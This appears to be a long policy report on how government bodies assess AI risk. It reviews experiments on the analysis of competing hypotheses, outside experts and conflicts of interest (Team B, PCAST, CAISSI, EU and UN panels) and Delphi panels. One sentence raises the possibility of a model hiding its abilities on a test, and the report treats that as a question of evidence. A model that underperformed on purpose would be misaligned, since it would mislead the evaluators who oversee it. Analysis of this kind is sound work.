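Mandel and colleagues give an example in which a hypothesis with four "highly consistent" ratings and one "highly inconsistent" rating loses to a hypothesis that the evidence barely bears on. They suspect the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who pointed out that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But intelligence questions are mostly about particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and one piece of contrary evidence rarely refutes such a claim.

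Analysts can also count the same evidence twice. If a third team borrows the second team's tools and also gets 14%, the staff have learnt very little, because the same tools would probably have produced the same result whatever the truth. Yet ACH has no rule against adding another −2 under "weak elicitation". *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an experiment in which ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

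The British Ministry of Defence's handbook comes closer to Bayes in one respect, because it tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, which is the probability that Bayes' rule requires. But it then has them turn the answers into scores and add them up. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities, so one item that is nearly impossible under a hypothesis almost rules it out. When scores are added, other evidence can offset that item. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, criticizes Heuer and his later co-author Randolph Pherson on related grounds, for tracing failures to emotion and bias and leaving out errors of logic.

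### Experiments on bias

Heuer designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to reduce confirmation bias, but the early evidence that it does so is thin. Lehner and colleagues (2008) studied 24 people in four groups, some with analytic experience and some without. Participants received evidence in stages, and later items supported a hypothesis that the early ones had counted against. The researchers measured how much participants' initial confidence in a hypothesis affected how they interpreted later evidence. ACH reduced this effect among people without experience but not among those with it, who had shown less of the effect to begin with. It did not seem to make participants more willing to change their minds. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, add that some of the control group already knew ACH and may have used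 it.

The study had only about six people in each group, too few for firm conclusions. RAND's review also lists a 2004 Mitre Corporation experiment with the same main result, but the same four researchers wrote it up, so it is probably the same experiment and shouldn't count twice.

Later work has been less favourable to analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Whitesmith (2019) had participants work through an intelligence scenario, with and without ACH, to see whether it reduced confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence arrives. Karvetski and Mandel report that it reduced neither.

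Confirmation bias may be rarer among analysts than the reformers assumed. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 62 Dutch military analysts problems in which an analyst who counted only supporting evidence would pick a different answer from one who also weighed opposing evidence. Most of them did not show the bias. A separate experiment with 161 staff and students at a British university varied only the layout of the evidence. Participants were less likely to show confirmation bias when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence in columns, which is the reverse of Heuer's matrix. Heuer's layout did no better than a paragraph of text. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to read along a line and finish one hypothesis before starting the next. If other researchers can repeat the result,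 assessment bodies could get some benefit just by swapping the matrix's rows and columns.

The same paper describes a trial by Maegherman and colleagues with 191 law students, who read about a suspect and then chose what further evidence to collect. Students trained in ACH did no better than those who had only received some information about cognitive bias. Both groups looked mainly for evidence that could clear the suspect. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

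The most recent experiment examined experts' bias towards the side that hires them, which matters a good deal for official work on AI. Otzipka and Volbert asked 159 people with training in legal psychology to judge the credibility of a child's allegations of abuse. They told each participant that they were working for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court. Participants working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the child's statement than those on the opposing side did, although their final credibility ratings were similar. ACH made no significant difference to the ratings or the choice of evidence.

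The study was a hard test of the matrix because German courts already require experts to consider alternative hypotheses and try to refute them, and the control group did so. It therefore shows only that the matrix adds little to an approach that is already careful. Even so, an analyst whose agency has promised to leave AI risks to industry is in much the same position as an expert hired by one side, and a matrix is unlikely to make her neutral.

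### Experiments on accuracy

The most informative test of accuracy used 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to learn ACH in a half-day session and then use it, while the others worked however they liked and were trained afterwards. Two papers report this same experiment. Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities the analysts gave at the end, and Dhami and colleagues analysed their written working.

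The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and had 12 clues about the man, such as his language and whether he had a job, along with the share of each tribe that fitted each clue. If the clues are independent, the correct answer by Bayes' rule is a 46% chance that he was a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda.

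On average, the probabilities ACH users gave were 26 percentage points from the correct ones, compared with 21 for the control group and 33 for numbers picked at random. The difference between the ACH and control groups could have been due to chance. The plausible range ran from ACH being 2 points better to 11 points worse, so the results are consistent with a small benefit but not a large one. When asked for the single most likely tribe, 36% of the ACH group and 33% of the control group chose correctly, compared with 25% expected from blind guessing.

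The analysts also gave probabilities that could not all be true. The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so each analyst's four figures should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 154% in the control group and 177% in the ACH group. Simple arithmetic helped far more than ACH did. Adjusting each analyst's figures to add up to 100% reduced the average error by 35%, and then averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%.

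The sizes of the tribes explain some of the difficulty. According to the written protocols, 13 of the 25 control analysts used the sizes, but only 3 of the 25 in the ACH group did. An analyst who weighed all 12 clues perfectly but ignored the sizes would have put the Acanda first, at 36%, just ahead of the Conda at 33%, although only one inhabitant in 20 is an Acanda. Dhami and colleagues say that ACH will depart from Bayes' rule when the starting probabilities are very unequal. Starting probabilities usually are unequal, which weakens the possible objection that the researchers chose a problem ACH was bound to get wrong. In the case of the low test score, for example, few people would start out thinking a faulty test exactly as likely as a weak model.

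ACH had one clear benefit, which was that it helped analysts judge how useful each clue was. The ACH group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the clues' real value, against 0.17 in the control group. But the ACH users didn't turn that knowledge into better probabilities, as one would expect if the first half of the method is sound but the scoring rule is flawed.

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with another procedure for individuals, which took them through Bayes' rule step by step. Neither method made the mock analysts more accurate or helped them deal with correlated evidence. The probabilities that participants gave for three hypotheses were less coherent after they used ACH than before. Pooled estimates were also more accurate when the researchers used the probabilities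 from before ACH.

These problems all came with exact statistics, which analysts seldom have, so Karvetski and Mandel tested 227 Canadian graduates with vaguer evidence. Participants judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using background checks that said "likely" or "highly likely" and informants with official reliability grades. There was no correct answer, so the researchers first asked participants what probabilities they attached to these words and grades, then checked whether their later judgements followed from those probabilities. The ACH group did no better than the control group on any of several coherence tests, and it gave uneven scores to evidence that should have counted equally for both hypotheses.

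Dhami and colleagues argue that if ACH doesn't help with a tidy problem, it won't help with a messy one. This is only partly convincing, because the analysts in the tribes problem received all four hypotheses and all 12 clues on paper. The problem therefore could not test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would have missed, which may well be the most valuable step for an institute with a surprising test result. The experiments give good reason to distrust the scores at the foot of the matrix, but they provide much less evidence about the usefulness of listing hypotheses at the top.

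### Broader papers

RAND's review examined a sample of 63 finished intelligence papers: 29 from the CIA, 14 from the National Intelligence Council and 20 from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency together. Eighteen showed some sign of a structured technique. Artner and colleagues found that papers using the techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes and implications, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue.

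This evidence is weaker than it sounds because alternative scenarios were the most common technique in the sample, and any paper with several scenarios considers more than one outcome. The reviewers also judged quality themselves and did not check accuracy. None of the 18 papers visibly used ACH, though analysts may have used it while preparing the papers without mentioning it.

Considering more outcomes may not improve predictions. The review mentions two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which writing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson replied that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will happen. That is a reasonable use, but it means an assessment body shouldn't judge an event's probability by how vividly its staff can describe it.

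The review suggests a sensible way to choose between techniques. It separates puzzles, which are factual questions whose answers somebody could find, from mysteries, which depend on events that haven't happened. The low test score is a puzzle, so a matrix of hypotheses suits it. The 2028 question is mostly a mystery, so assumptions checks, indicators and scenarios are more useful for it.

### Transparency as the real aim

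Supporters of structured techniques often say the main purpose is to let colleagues and readers see how an analyst reached her conclusion and challenge it, so the techniques shouldn't be judged on accuracy. The US National Academies list better teamwork and a documented line of reasoning among the aims. This defence should be tested properly, because a minister who can't check an estimate against events would gain a lot from being able to check its reasoning.

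The written protocols of the 50 British analysts show that only 5 of the 25 ACH users followed the central instruction to count only inconsistent evidence, while 19 added up both consistent and inconsistent evidence. Only one applied the scoring scale consistently from one clue to the next. Nine of the 25 reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. In the control group, all 16 conclusions that the researchers could check matched the working that came before them.

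A reader of those nine matrices would have seen a neat record of reasoning that did not lead to the stated conclusion. A reader who trusts such a record is worse off than one who has no record. But the researchers caught the mismatch because they had the matrices to inspect, and a supervisor could have done the same. Transparency therefore depends on someone at the assessment body comparing the matrix with the conclusion before the estimate goes out, which takes a few minutes.

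Transparency also probably doesn't require ACH in particular. The control group only had to say which evidence was most useful, how strong the case was and why they had rejected the alternatives. Without any training, 16 of the 25 drew a matrix, and 14 of those put the hypotheses across the top, as Heuer recommended. Asking analysts to show their reasoning seems to produce most of the documentation that ACH does.

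ACH users were more likely to take account of every clue, with 23 of 25 listing all 12, compared with 17 in the control group. Some benefits of the techniques remain untested. Heuer thought the matrix would help groups find out where they disagreed, but nearly all the experiments studied people working alone. The one group study that Dhami and colleagues describe had nine teams of three students, and it had no comparison group because every team used ACH. If a testing laboratory and an intelligence agency dispute the low score, a matrix could at least show them which row they disagree about.

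The evidence doesn't support the assumption that a structured technique can do no harm. Mandel and Tetlock, in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018), reject the idea that judgements made without a technique must be intuitive and flawed, and they think it is probably also wrong to assume that an imperfect technique is better than none. ACH users in the experiments neglected starting probabilities and gave less coherent figures. Following a technique carefully doesn't help a minister if the resulting probabilities add up to 177%. A sensible compromise for an institute would be to keep the matrix as a worksheet, write the starting probabilities above the columns, fill the cells with rough chances instead of scores, and drop the totals.

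### Joining the techniques to forecasting

RAND returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), which proposes that analysts add forecasting to the techniques they already use. Forecasters write precisely worded questions and answer them with numerical probabilities. Analysts would do this alongside scenario planning, red teaming (in which they reason as an adversary would) and similar techniques. The proposal is easier for agencies to accept because nobody has to abandon a method that the training courses already teach, but it also keeps the parts of those methods that did badly in experiments.

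The strongest argument for combining scenarios and indicators with forecasting questions is that the questions add the dates and odds that scenarios and indicators usually lack. Scenarios and indicators, in turn, help analysts decide what to watch for and which questions are worth asking. For example, the vague indicator "AI systems take on longer research tasks" could become "By 30 June 2027, will a developer publish evidence that an AI system completed a research project of at least three weeks with no human decisions after the choice of topic?" Staff could score their answers within months, long before the 2028 question has an answer.

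Analysts should probably write down their probabilities before filling in the ACH matrix, then explain any change, because pooled judgements were more accurate before people used ACH than after. This result comes from mock analysts, so an agency would be wise to try both orders on its own staff.

An analyst can also use a forecast on an indicator to check her main estimate. Suppose she gives the June 2027 event a 50% chance. She thinks the chance of a months-long team project by the end of 2028 will rise to 55% if the event happens and fall to 15% if it doesn't. The average of the two is 35%, which matches her published figure. If she had written 60% and 30%, the average would be 45%, and she would have to change one of her numbers before publishing the estimate.

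## Outside experts: selection, independence and conflicts of interest

Structured techniques help analysts use what they know, but they cannot supply knowledge that nobody on the staff has. For that, an assessment body needs outside experts, meaning contributors who are not on its staff. Officials often call these experts independent, but how much independence they need depends on their task.

### Four jobs for an outsider

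In the hypothetical test, a frontier model told to break into a company's network completed only 12% of the tasks. An outsider could help the staff in four ways.

One role of outside experts is to supply facts. An engineer at the developer might tell the testers that the model loses track of long jobs unless the software around it keeps notes. She probably owns shares in the company, but this hardly matters, because the testers can check her claim by adding the notes and running the test again.

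Outside experts can also review the draft. A network specialist might object that the test network resembles a bank's systems of ten years ago. Reviewers need enough distance from the authors to be blunt. Their biases do limited damage because the staff can reject bad comments.

An outside team can also write a rival assessment from the same evidence. The team can favor one side, as long as readers know this and someone competent compares the two assessments.

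Finally, an outsider can certify to the public that a test was sound or that a company has met a standard. A conflict of interest does the most harm in this role, because the public relies on the certifier's word instead of checking. The US government is considering a similar arrangement. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force has suggested that independent auditors could report to corporate boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance. Verification by officials matters because, as the Associated Press points out, AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their work.

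A government creates a problem when it recruits experts for one job and then uses them for another. For example, a panel of chief executives could supply excellent information about chips and data centres. But if a minister later cites the panel's report as proof that the risks are under control, she is using the executives to certify their own industry.

### The argument for outsiders

The argument for using outsiders has four premises: the staff lack some knowledge they need, outsiders have it, outsiders will report it candidly, and the staff can use what they hear. If any of these is false, the advice is useless or harmful.

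Government staff mostly do lack knowledge, at least in the United States. The Associated Press notes that the administration's first two senior AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were experts in technology investment, not in testing models. Even good testers have to keep relearning how to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the AP that older tests of AI agents looked only at the final result, such as whether the agent had booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't read all the agent's steps can miss a serious mistake.

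Whether outside experts have the knowledge a government lacks depends on the question. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say that much of the best information about the automation of AI research "remains inside company walls". By contrast, they recall that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and that Google described in 2022 how performance grows with computing power and data. An academic who had read those papers knew a good deal about the frontier, but today a professor of machine learning may know less about the newest model than a junior employee of its developer.

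Estimating the harm an AI model could do takes some knowledge that AI companies don't have. Whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen depends on what usually goes wrong in the lab, which microbiologists know. Whether an automated cyberattack would work on a hospital depends on how old the hospital's equipment is. Experts with this kind of knowledge are fairly easy to find, and few depend on an AI company for their income.

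The weakest premise is that experts will be candid. Most people who know the frontier models from the inside work for a developer or have invested in one. Some still speak up, as AI company employees did in an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development. Fist and colleagues wrote their recommendations in response to that letter. But an assessment body can't count on such letters, and it needs some idea of how far to trust experts who have a stake in the outcome.

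Suppose a developer's engineer calls a model safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 60% of the time when it is dangerous. An official who initially thought the two equally likely should be only 60% confident that the model is safe after hearing him call it safe. The engineer calls the model dangerous 40% of the time when it is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is safe, so after a warning she should be 80% confident that it is dangerous. The warning should change her view far more than the reassurance because it goes against the engineer's interests. The difference shrinks if warnings also benefit the developer, for instance because frightened governments write rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

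The last premise is that staff can use the advice. When two outside experts disagree about whether a test was fair, someone at the assessment body has to decide who is right. A body that relies on outsiders because its staff know too little may be unable to make that decision. Outside experts are therefore a poor substitute for staff, and an assessment body probably gets more from them as its own staff improve.

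### Team B

The best-known rival assessment dates from 1976. Critics of the CIA, including members of a board that advised the president on intelligence, believed that National Intelligence Estimates played down the Soviet nuclear threat. George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, agreed to an experiment in which government analysts would draft the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces as usual, while three groups of outsiders wrote their own assessments from the same secret material. Two groups studied technical questions about Soviet air defences and missile accuracy, and caused little controversy. The third studied Soviet objectives, and is the group usually called Team B.

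Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team. Its members and advisers included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency; Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence; and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young official at the arms control agency. According to the team's own report, the organisers deliberately picked experienced analysts known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the official consensus.

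As expected, the team reached a more pessimistic view, concluding that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and meant to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the CIA's analysts of mirror imaging, because they had counted Soviet weapons carefully but assumed that Moscow, like Washington, mainly wanted to deter an attack.

Several of Team B's judgements about weapons were wrong. The team expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. In 1983 the CIA told Congress that Soviet spending on new weapons had barely grown since 1976. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the official estimates from 1974 onwards had exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces, so they were already too alarming on that question when Team B criticised them as complacent.

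The team looked for signs of a Soviet system that could detect submarines without listening for them, and found none in service. Its members found this hard to understand, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed such a system without the Americans noticing. This could have been true, but the failure to find the system was a reason to think it less likely. If an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a hidden system exists, and a search would find it half the time, finding nothing should lower her estimate to about 11%. Someone who takes a model's low test score as a sign that it is hiding its abilities risks the same mistake, unless she can explain why a model hiding its abilities would score lower than a weak one.

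Team B's defenders have some good answers. Pipes said a second balanced team would have been pointless, since the government already had one. The charge of mirror imaging had substance, and even critics of the exercise accepted some of the complaints about how the CIA wrote its estimates. In the 1960s the agencies had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, so it was reasonable to suspect they were doing it again. Defenders also say the team's main subject was Soviet intentions, and that a wrong bomber count proves little about those. Documents that emerged after the Cold War show that the Warsaw Pact planned for extensive use of nuclear weapons in a European war.

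That last reply is only partly convincing. Military staffs plan for wars their leaders dread, and former Soviet officials who spoke to American researchers in the 1990s described a leadership more frightened of nuclear war than Team B had supposed. And if no number of wrong predictions about weapons could count against the team's claim about intentions, it is hard to see how the CIA could have answered it.

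The selection of Team B's members did more damage than any single error. The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the episode in 1978 and concluded that the team's make-up had settled the outcome in advance. If an organiser picks ten people because they hold a view, they will probably endorse it whether or not it is true, so their agreement is no evidence for it. Only their arguments can count as evidence, and someone neutral has to weigh them, but nobody had that job in 1976. Participants recalled that the outsiders, who were senior and practised in debate, overwhelmed the younger CIA analysts when the two sides met. The story soon reached the newspapers, and the agencies' estimate that winter was more pessimistic than earlier ones, though people still dispute how much of the change Team B caused.

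An assessment body could easily repeat the experiment on AI and get either result, depending on whom it chose. A team of researchers who had resigned from AI companies in alarm would find the official estimate complacent, and a team of investors would find it hysterical. A body that wants a rival view should commission both teams, or choose people who have not taken a public position, and name the judge before anyone starts writing.

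### The president's science advisers

In October, the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a separate report on AI risk from a panel of outsiders, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). According to Gold, it will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

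President Trump appointed 13 members to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) in March. Almost all of them were current or former chief executives of technology companies (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). The members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. The only university scientist is John Martinis, a physicist. The council may have up to 24 members, and the White House said it would appoint more.

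Presidents have always put business people on the council, but usually of a different kind. Taylor reports that eight of the 15 people who served during Trump's first term were university scientists, and five of the seven from industry were heads of research or chief technology officers. Under President Biden, R&D World's *A science council without scientists* reports, 20 of 30 members belonged to the National Academies, the honorary societies that also advise the government on science. Some of the new members also have backgrounds in science or engineering. The National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists Brin, Huang and Su as members of the National Academy of Engineering, and Martinis has a Nobel Prize.

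R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) lists each member's financial ties. Nvidia took in $216 billion last year, nearly 90% of it from data centres and AI. Oracle has an agreement worth more than $300 billion over five years to provide computing infrastructure for OpenAI. Marc Andreessen's investment firm owns stakes in OpenAI, xAI and the French developer Mistral. Even Jacob DeWitte, who runs a nuclear power company, has a deal to supply electricity for Meta's data centres.

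The headline slightly overstates the case, because the magazine's details show a clear stake in AI for only 11 of the 13. The exceptions are Martinis, who co-founded a quantum computing company, and David Friedberg, who invests in farm technology and biotechnology.

The members' interests would conflict on some questions. For example, Zuckerberg competes with OpenAI while Ellison sells to it, so they might disagree about whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate. But nearly all the members would lose money if the government slowed the whole industry down, so their biases don't cancel out on the question of whether AI is advancing too fast. Their judgement could still be right, but a reassuring report from them would be weak evidence by itself, for the same reason as the engineer's reassurance. A report recommending strict limits would be remarkable because it would go against their financial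 interests.

The co-chairs matter as much as the members. One is Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, who told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). By contrast, an NPR report published by KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), says that Sacks backed leading AI executives' warnings and the idea of a slowdown, and quotes him as telling them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The quoted words read more like a dare than an endorsement. They fit the view that companies which fear their own products should slow down by themselves, without involving the government.

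Reuters' *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* notes that Sacks is also an external adviser to the task force. He therefore advises the body that commissioned the report and co-chairs the body that will write it. The other co-chair, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, also helps manage CAISSI, so he is involved in both the official test results and the outside panel that may have to rely on them.

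PCAST could still produce a useful report. FedScoop's *Scientists must be empowered — not replaced — by AI* describes how its predecessor voted unanimously in 2024 to approve a study of AI in scientific research, after almost an hour of public discussion. Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer at Microsoft, took part and asked his colleagues to "keep an eye on the rough edges". Like the present council, that panel included an AI executive, but it also had university scientists. Its subject was also less contentious, since nobody's revenue depended on whether AI would help researchers. If the present council discusses its draft in public, outsiders will at least hear which risks the members raised and how they dealt with them.

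### Four panels compared

| Panel | Who appoints | Who pays | What members disclose | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAST | The president | The US government; members are volunteers | Depends on their legal status; financial reports are usually confidential | What officials share, plus what members know from their own companies |
| US National Academies committees | The Academies | Usually the agency that wants the study; members are unpaid | Interests, to the Academies, which announce any conflict they accept as unavoidable | Published research and what agencies or companies offer; classified material in some studies |
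| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | The Commission | A public declaration of interests | Company information that the Commission can demand |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The UN supports the work | Financial, professional and personal conflicts | Mostly published research |

The president both appoints the members of PCAST and receives its advice. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), the order that created the council, reserves seats for the president's science adviser and his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The other members come from outside government and are supposed to have "diverse perspectives", according to the Benton Institute's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, but the order lets the president decide what counts as diverse.

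The National Academies are a private non-profit that Congress chartered in 1863. An agency pays for a study but doesn't choose the committee, and the Academies publish the proposed names so that the public can object. Outside reviewers then read the draft report. Full studies often take more than a year, but the Academies also do shorter ones. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) mentions a recent "rapid expert consultation" on what AI means for cybersecurity. The Academies have recently studied two of PCAST's three topics, cybersecurity and biosecurity, so the council's staff could begin by checking where its draft departs from those reports.

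The European Union has the strictest rule on independence. Its AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of any AI provider, and the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/454 sets out how the panel works and caps it at 60 experts. The independence rule excludes the people who know the newest models best. To compensate, the law lets the panel ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and lets the Commission appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. The experts can also send the EU's AI Office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the Union.

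PCAST, by contrast, includes Huang and Zuckerberg, who know a great deal about the frontier through their own companies, but nothing in the order obliges them to share that knowledge with their colleagues. The European approach seems better in principle, because a panel can be both independent and well informed only if someone else can compel disclosure. How well it works will depend on how often the Commission uses its powers against large companies that object.

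The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, which prevents one country or company from dominating the panel. This matters to governments that trust neither the United States nor China. But the panel only reviews existing research and can't make a developer answer a question, so it can tell a small country what scientists agree on but can't certify that a particular model is safe.

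### The dispute over CAISSI

A testing centre inside government can lose its independence to politicians as well as to industry. That is the worry about CAISSI now that, as the Associated Press reported in November 2026, the administration has asked the centre's officials to report informally to the White House. CAISSI also has no permanent head and no longer publishes its research.

According to Reuters, an unnamed official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. Six months before the move, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre.

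The supporters' hope that proximity will bring prominence and money is plausible. A small unit deep inside the Commerce Department can find a dangerous flaw and have nobody senior to tell. A director with access to the president's science adviser is also better placed to get a larger budget. Industry hostility is not uniform either, as OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

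Critics worry about more than altered findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, questioned what government testing is for if AI companies are to hire their own evaluators.

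CAISI is in an awkward position because it both evaluates models and serves as industry's main contact in government. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that it kept both jobs when the government renamed it in 2025. Testing is still largely voluntary, so a developer may be less willing to cooperate after CAISI staff publish a harsh finding.

Both sides could get most of what they want if CAISSI published its test results on a fixed schedule, as national statistics offices in many countries do with unemployment figures. Those offices sit inside government and depend on it for money, but because the dates are set in advance, a minister who dislikes a figure can't quietly hold it back. CAISSI could, for instance, release a summary 60 days after each model goes on sale, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The officials could then report to whomever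 the president likes. Without some such commitment, the supporters are asking the public to trust that influence will run only one way.

### What the remedies can do

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. It works best for interests that readers couldn't have guessed, such as a professor's consulting fees from a developer whose model she is reviewing. It does much less for PCAST, because readers already know that Huang runs Nvidia. Readers who know about a conflict still have to decide how much to discount the advice, from slightly to almost entirely.

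Recusal goes further by keeping the conflicted person out of the decision. Nominees for senior federal posts promise not to take part in matters that would directly affect their finances unless they first get a written waiver, as one ethics agreement published by the U.S. Office of Government Ethics shows. The same conflict-of-interest law covers advisers who count as temporary government employees, though officials can waive it for advisory committee members whose expertise they need. The law also tends not to cover broad policy questions that affect large and varied groups, so it may well not apply to a general report on AI risk.

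Strict recusal would remove most of PCAST. If the 11 members with a clear stake in AI left the discussion, Friedberg and Martinis would have to write the risk report with whatever help the co-chairs gave them. Recusal works better on a panel where few members have conflicts. For PCAST, it would make more sense to let the conflicted members supply facts and have people without a stake draw the conclusions.

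Choosing panel members who disagree about the question at hand is more useful than adding a few critics to a panel of executives, who can outvote them. A panel on the 2028 question, about AI systems completing months-long research projects, might include a developer's head of research, an academic who doubts that test results carry over to real projects, and a measurement specialist with no stake in either answer. If those three agreed on a likelihood, their agreement would be much stronger evidence than agreement among three investors.

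Fixed terms protect experts from the official who appointed them only if that official can't remove them early. In 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed and replaced the entire committee that advises on vaccines, according to Reuters' *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee*. In May 2026 he removed the chair and vice chair of a second panel, which decides which preventive care insurers must cover without charge, and he later named eight new members. The Supreme Court had upheld his authority over that panel. An official can also silence experts without dismissing them. The second panel had not met for a year, partly because the department cancelled or postponed its meetings.

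### Federally funded research centres as assessors

A more ambitious remedy is to give the job to a federally funded research and development centre, a private, non-profit organisation, often run by a university, that does long-term research for a government sponsor. Examples include the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Federal rules give these centres unusual access to sensitive government and company data, and in return limit their outside work and forbid them to compete with private firms. Their agreements typically run for five years and are renewable, so they are less likely to lose their income over one unwelcome report than a consultant who has to win new business every few months.

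The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using outside experts to check the US government's classified tests of AI hacking ability. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous enough for special treatment, and also decides which models have crossed it. Participating developers then give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model. No technical experts outside this process check it for errors. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would name research centres as third-party assessors, and agencies would keep the final decision.

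The case for the centres is strong on independence from industry. They don't depend on developers for funding and have nothing to gain from a particular verdict on a model. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and several have worked on AI and cybersecurity for years. They could also hire for the long term, which is difficult for a testing centre that loses its director within days.

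But the centres are much less independent of government. The federation counts their working relationships with the agencies that will do the benchmarking as an advantage. Those relationships would help the centres get started, but would also make it uncomfortable for them to tell the National Security Agency that its threshold was in the wrong place. A centre that gets most of its income from the Defense Department is well suited to checking a company's claims, but less so the department's.

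An agency could reduce the problem by having a different sponsor pay for the work. For instance, Congress could pay a centre that normally serves the Energy Department to assess tests designed by the National Security Agency. It could also require the centre to send its conclusions to the agency and the relevant congressional committees at the same time.

A further assessor would also take time and resources. The federation concedes this but thinks the burden is manageable, which may not be true with only 30 days of access. If agency staff need three weeks to run their tests, the assessor has nine days left to repeat the important ones. It would be better for the centre to check the test itself before any model arrives, by looking at the tasks, the scoring and how hard testers try to elicit capabilities. It could then spend the nine days on the few results that would change the decision.

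## Expert panels: collecting and combining numerical judgements

Once an assessment body has found good outside experts, it has to turn their opinions into something a minister can use. If staff ask ten experts how likely a frontier model is to help a criminal write working malware, they may get ten different numbers. They can report all ten, choose the one they trust most, or combine them into one number, called a pooled estimate. How staff collect and combine the answers can change the pooled estimate a great deal.

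### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

When a panel estimates what share of a set of tasks a new model will complete, each expert makes some errors of her own, perhaps because she misremembers an earlier result or is pessimistic by temperament. The experts may also share an error, for instance because they have all read the same misleading report. Individual errors fall on both sides of the truth, so they partly cancel when staff average the answers. A shared error pushes every answer in the same direction, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

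Let *s* be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the individual errors and *c* the typical size of the shared one. If the individual errors are independent, the typical error of an average of *n* experts is:

> √(c² + s² ÷ n)

If experts have individual errors of 20 points and a shared error of 10, one expert is typically off by about 22 points, the average of 16 experts by about 11, and the average of 1,000 by about 10. The average of five experts who were each typically off by about 22 points, but shared no error, would be as accurate as the average of the 1,000.

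Experts on a panel about AI probably share many errors, because most outsiders rely on the same public test results and company reports. A panel of 50 academics may therefore gain more from adding one microbiologist or one engineer from an AI developer than from adding another 50 academics.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method early in the Cold War as an alternative to committee meetings, where the most senior or talkative person tends to determine the outcome. A typical Delphi study has five steps.

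1. The organisers write the questions, define the terms and recruit the experts.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The organisers send everyone the answers and reasons without names.
4. Each expert reconsiders and answers again.
5. The organisers repeat the third and fourth steps, either for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop moving, and then report the final answers and their spread.

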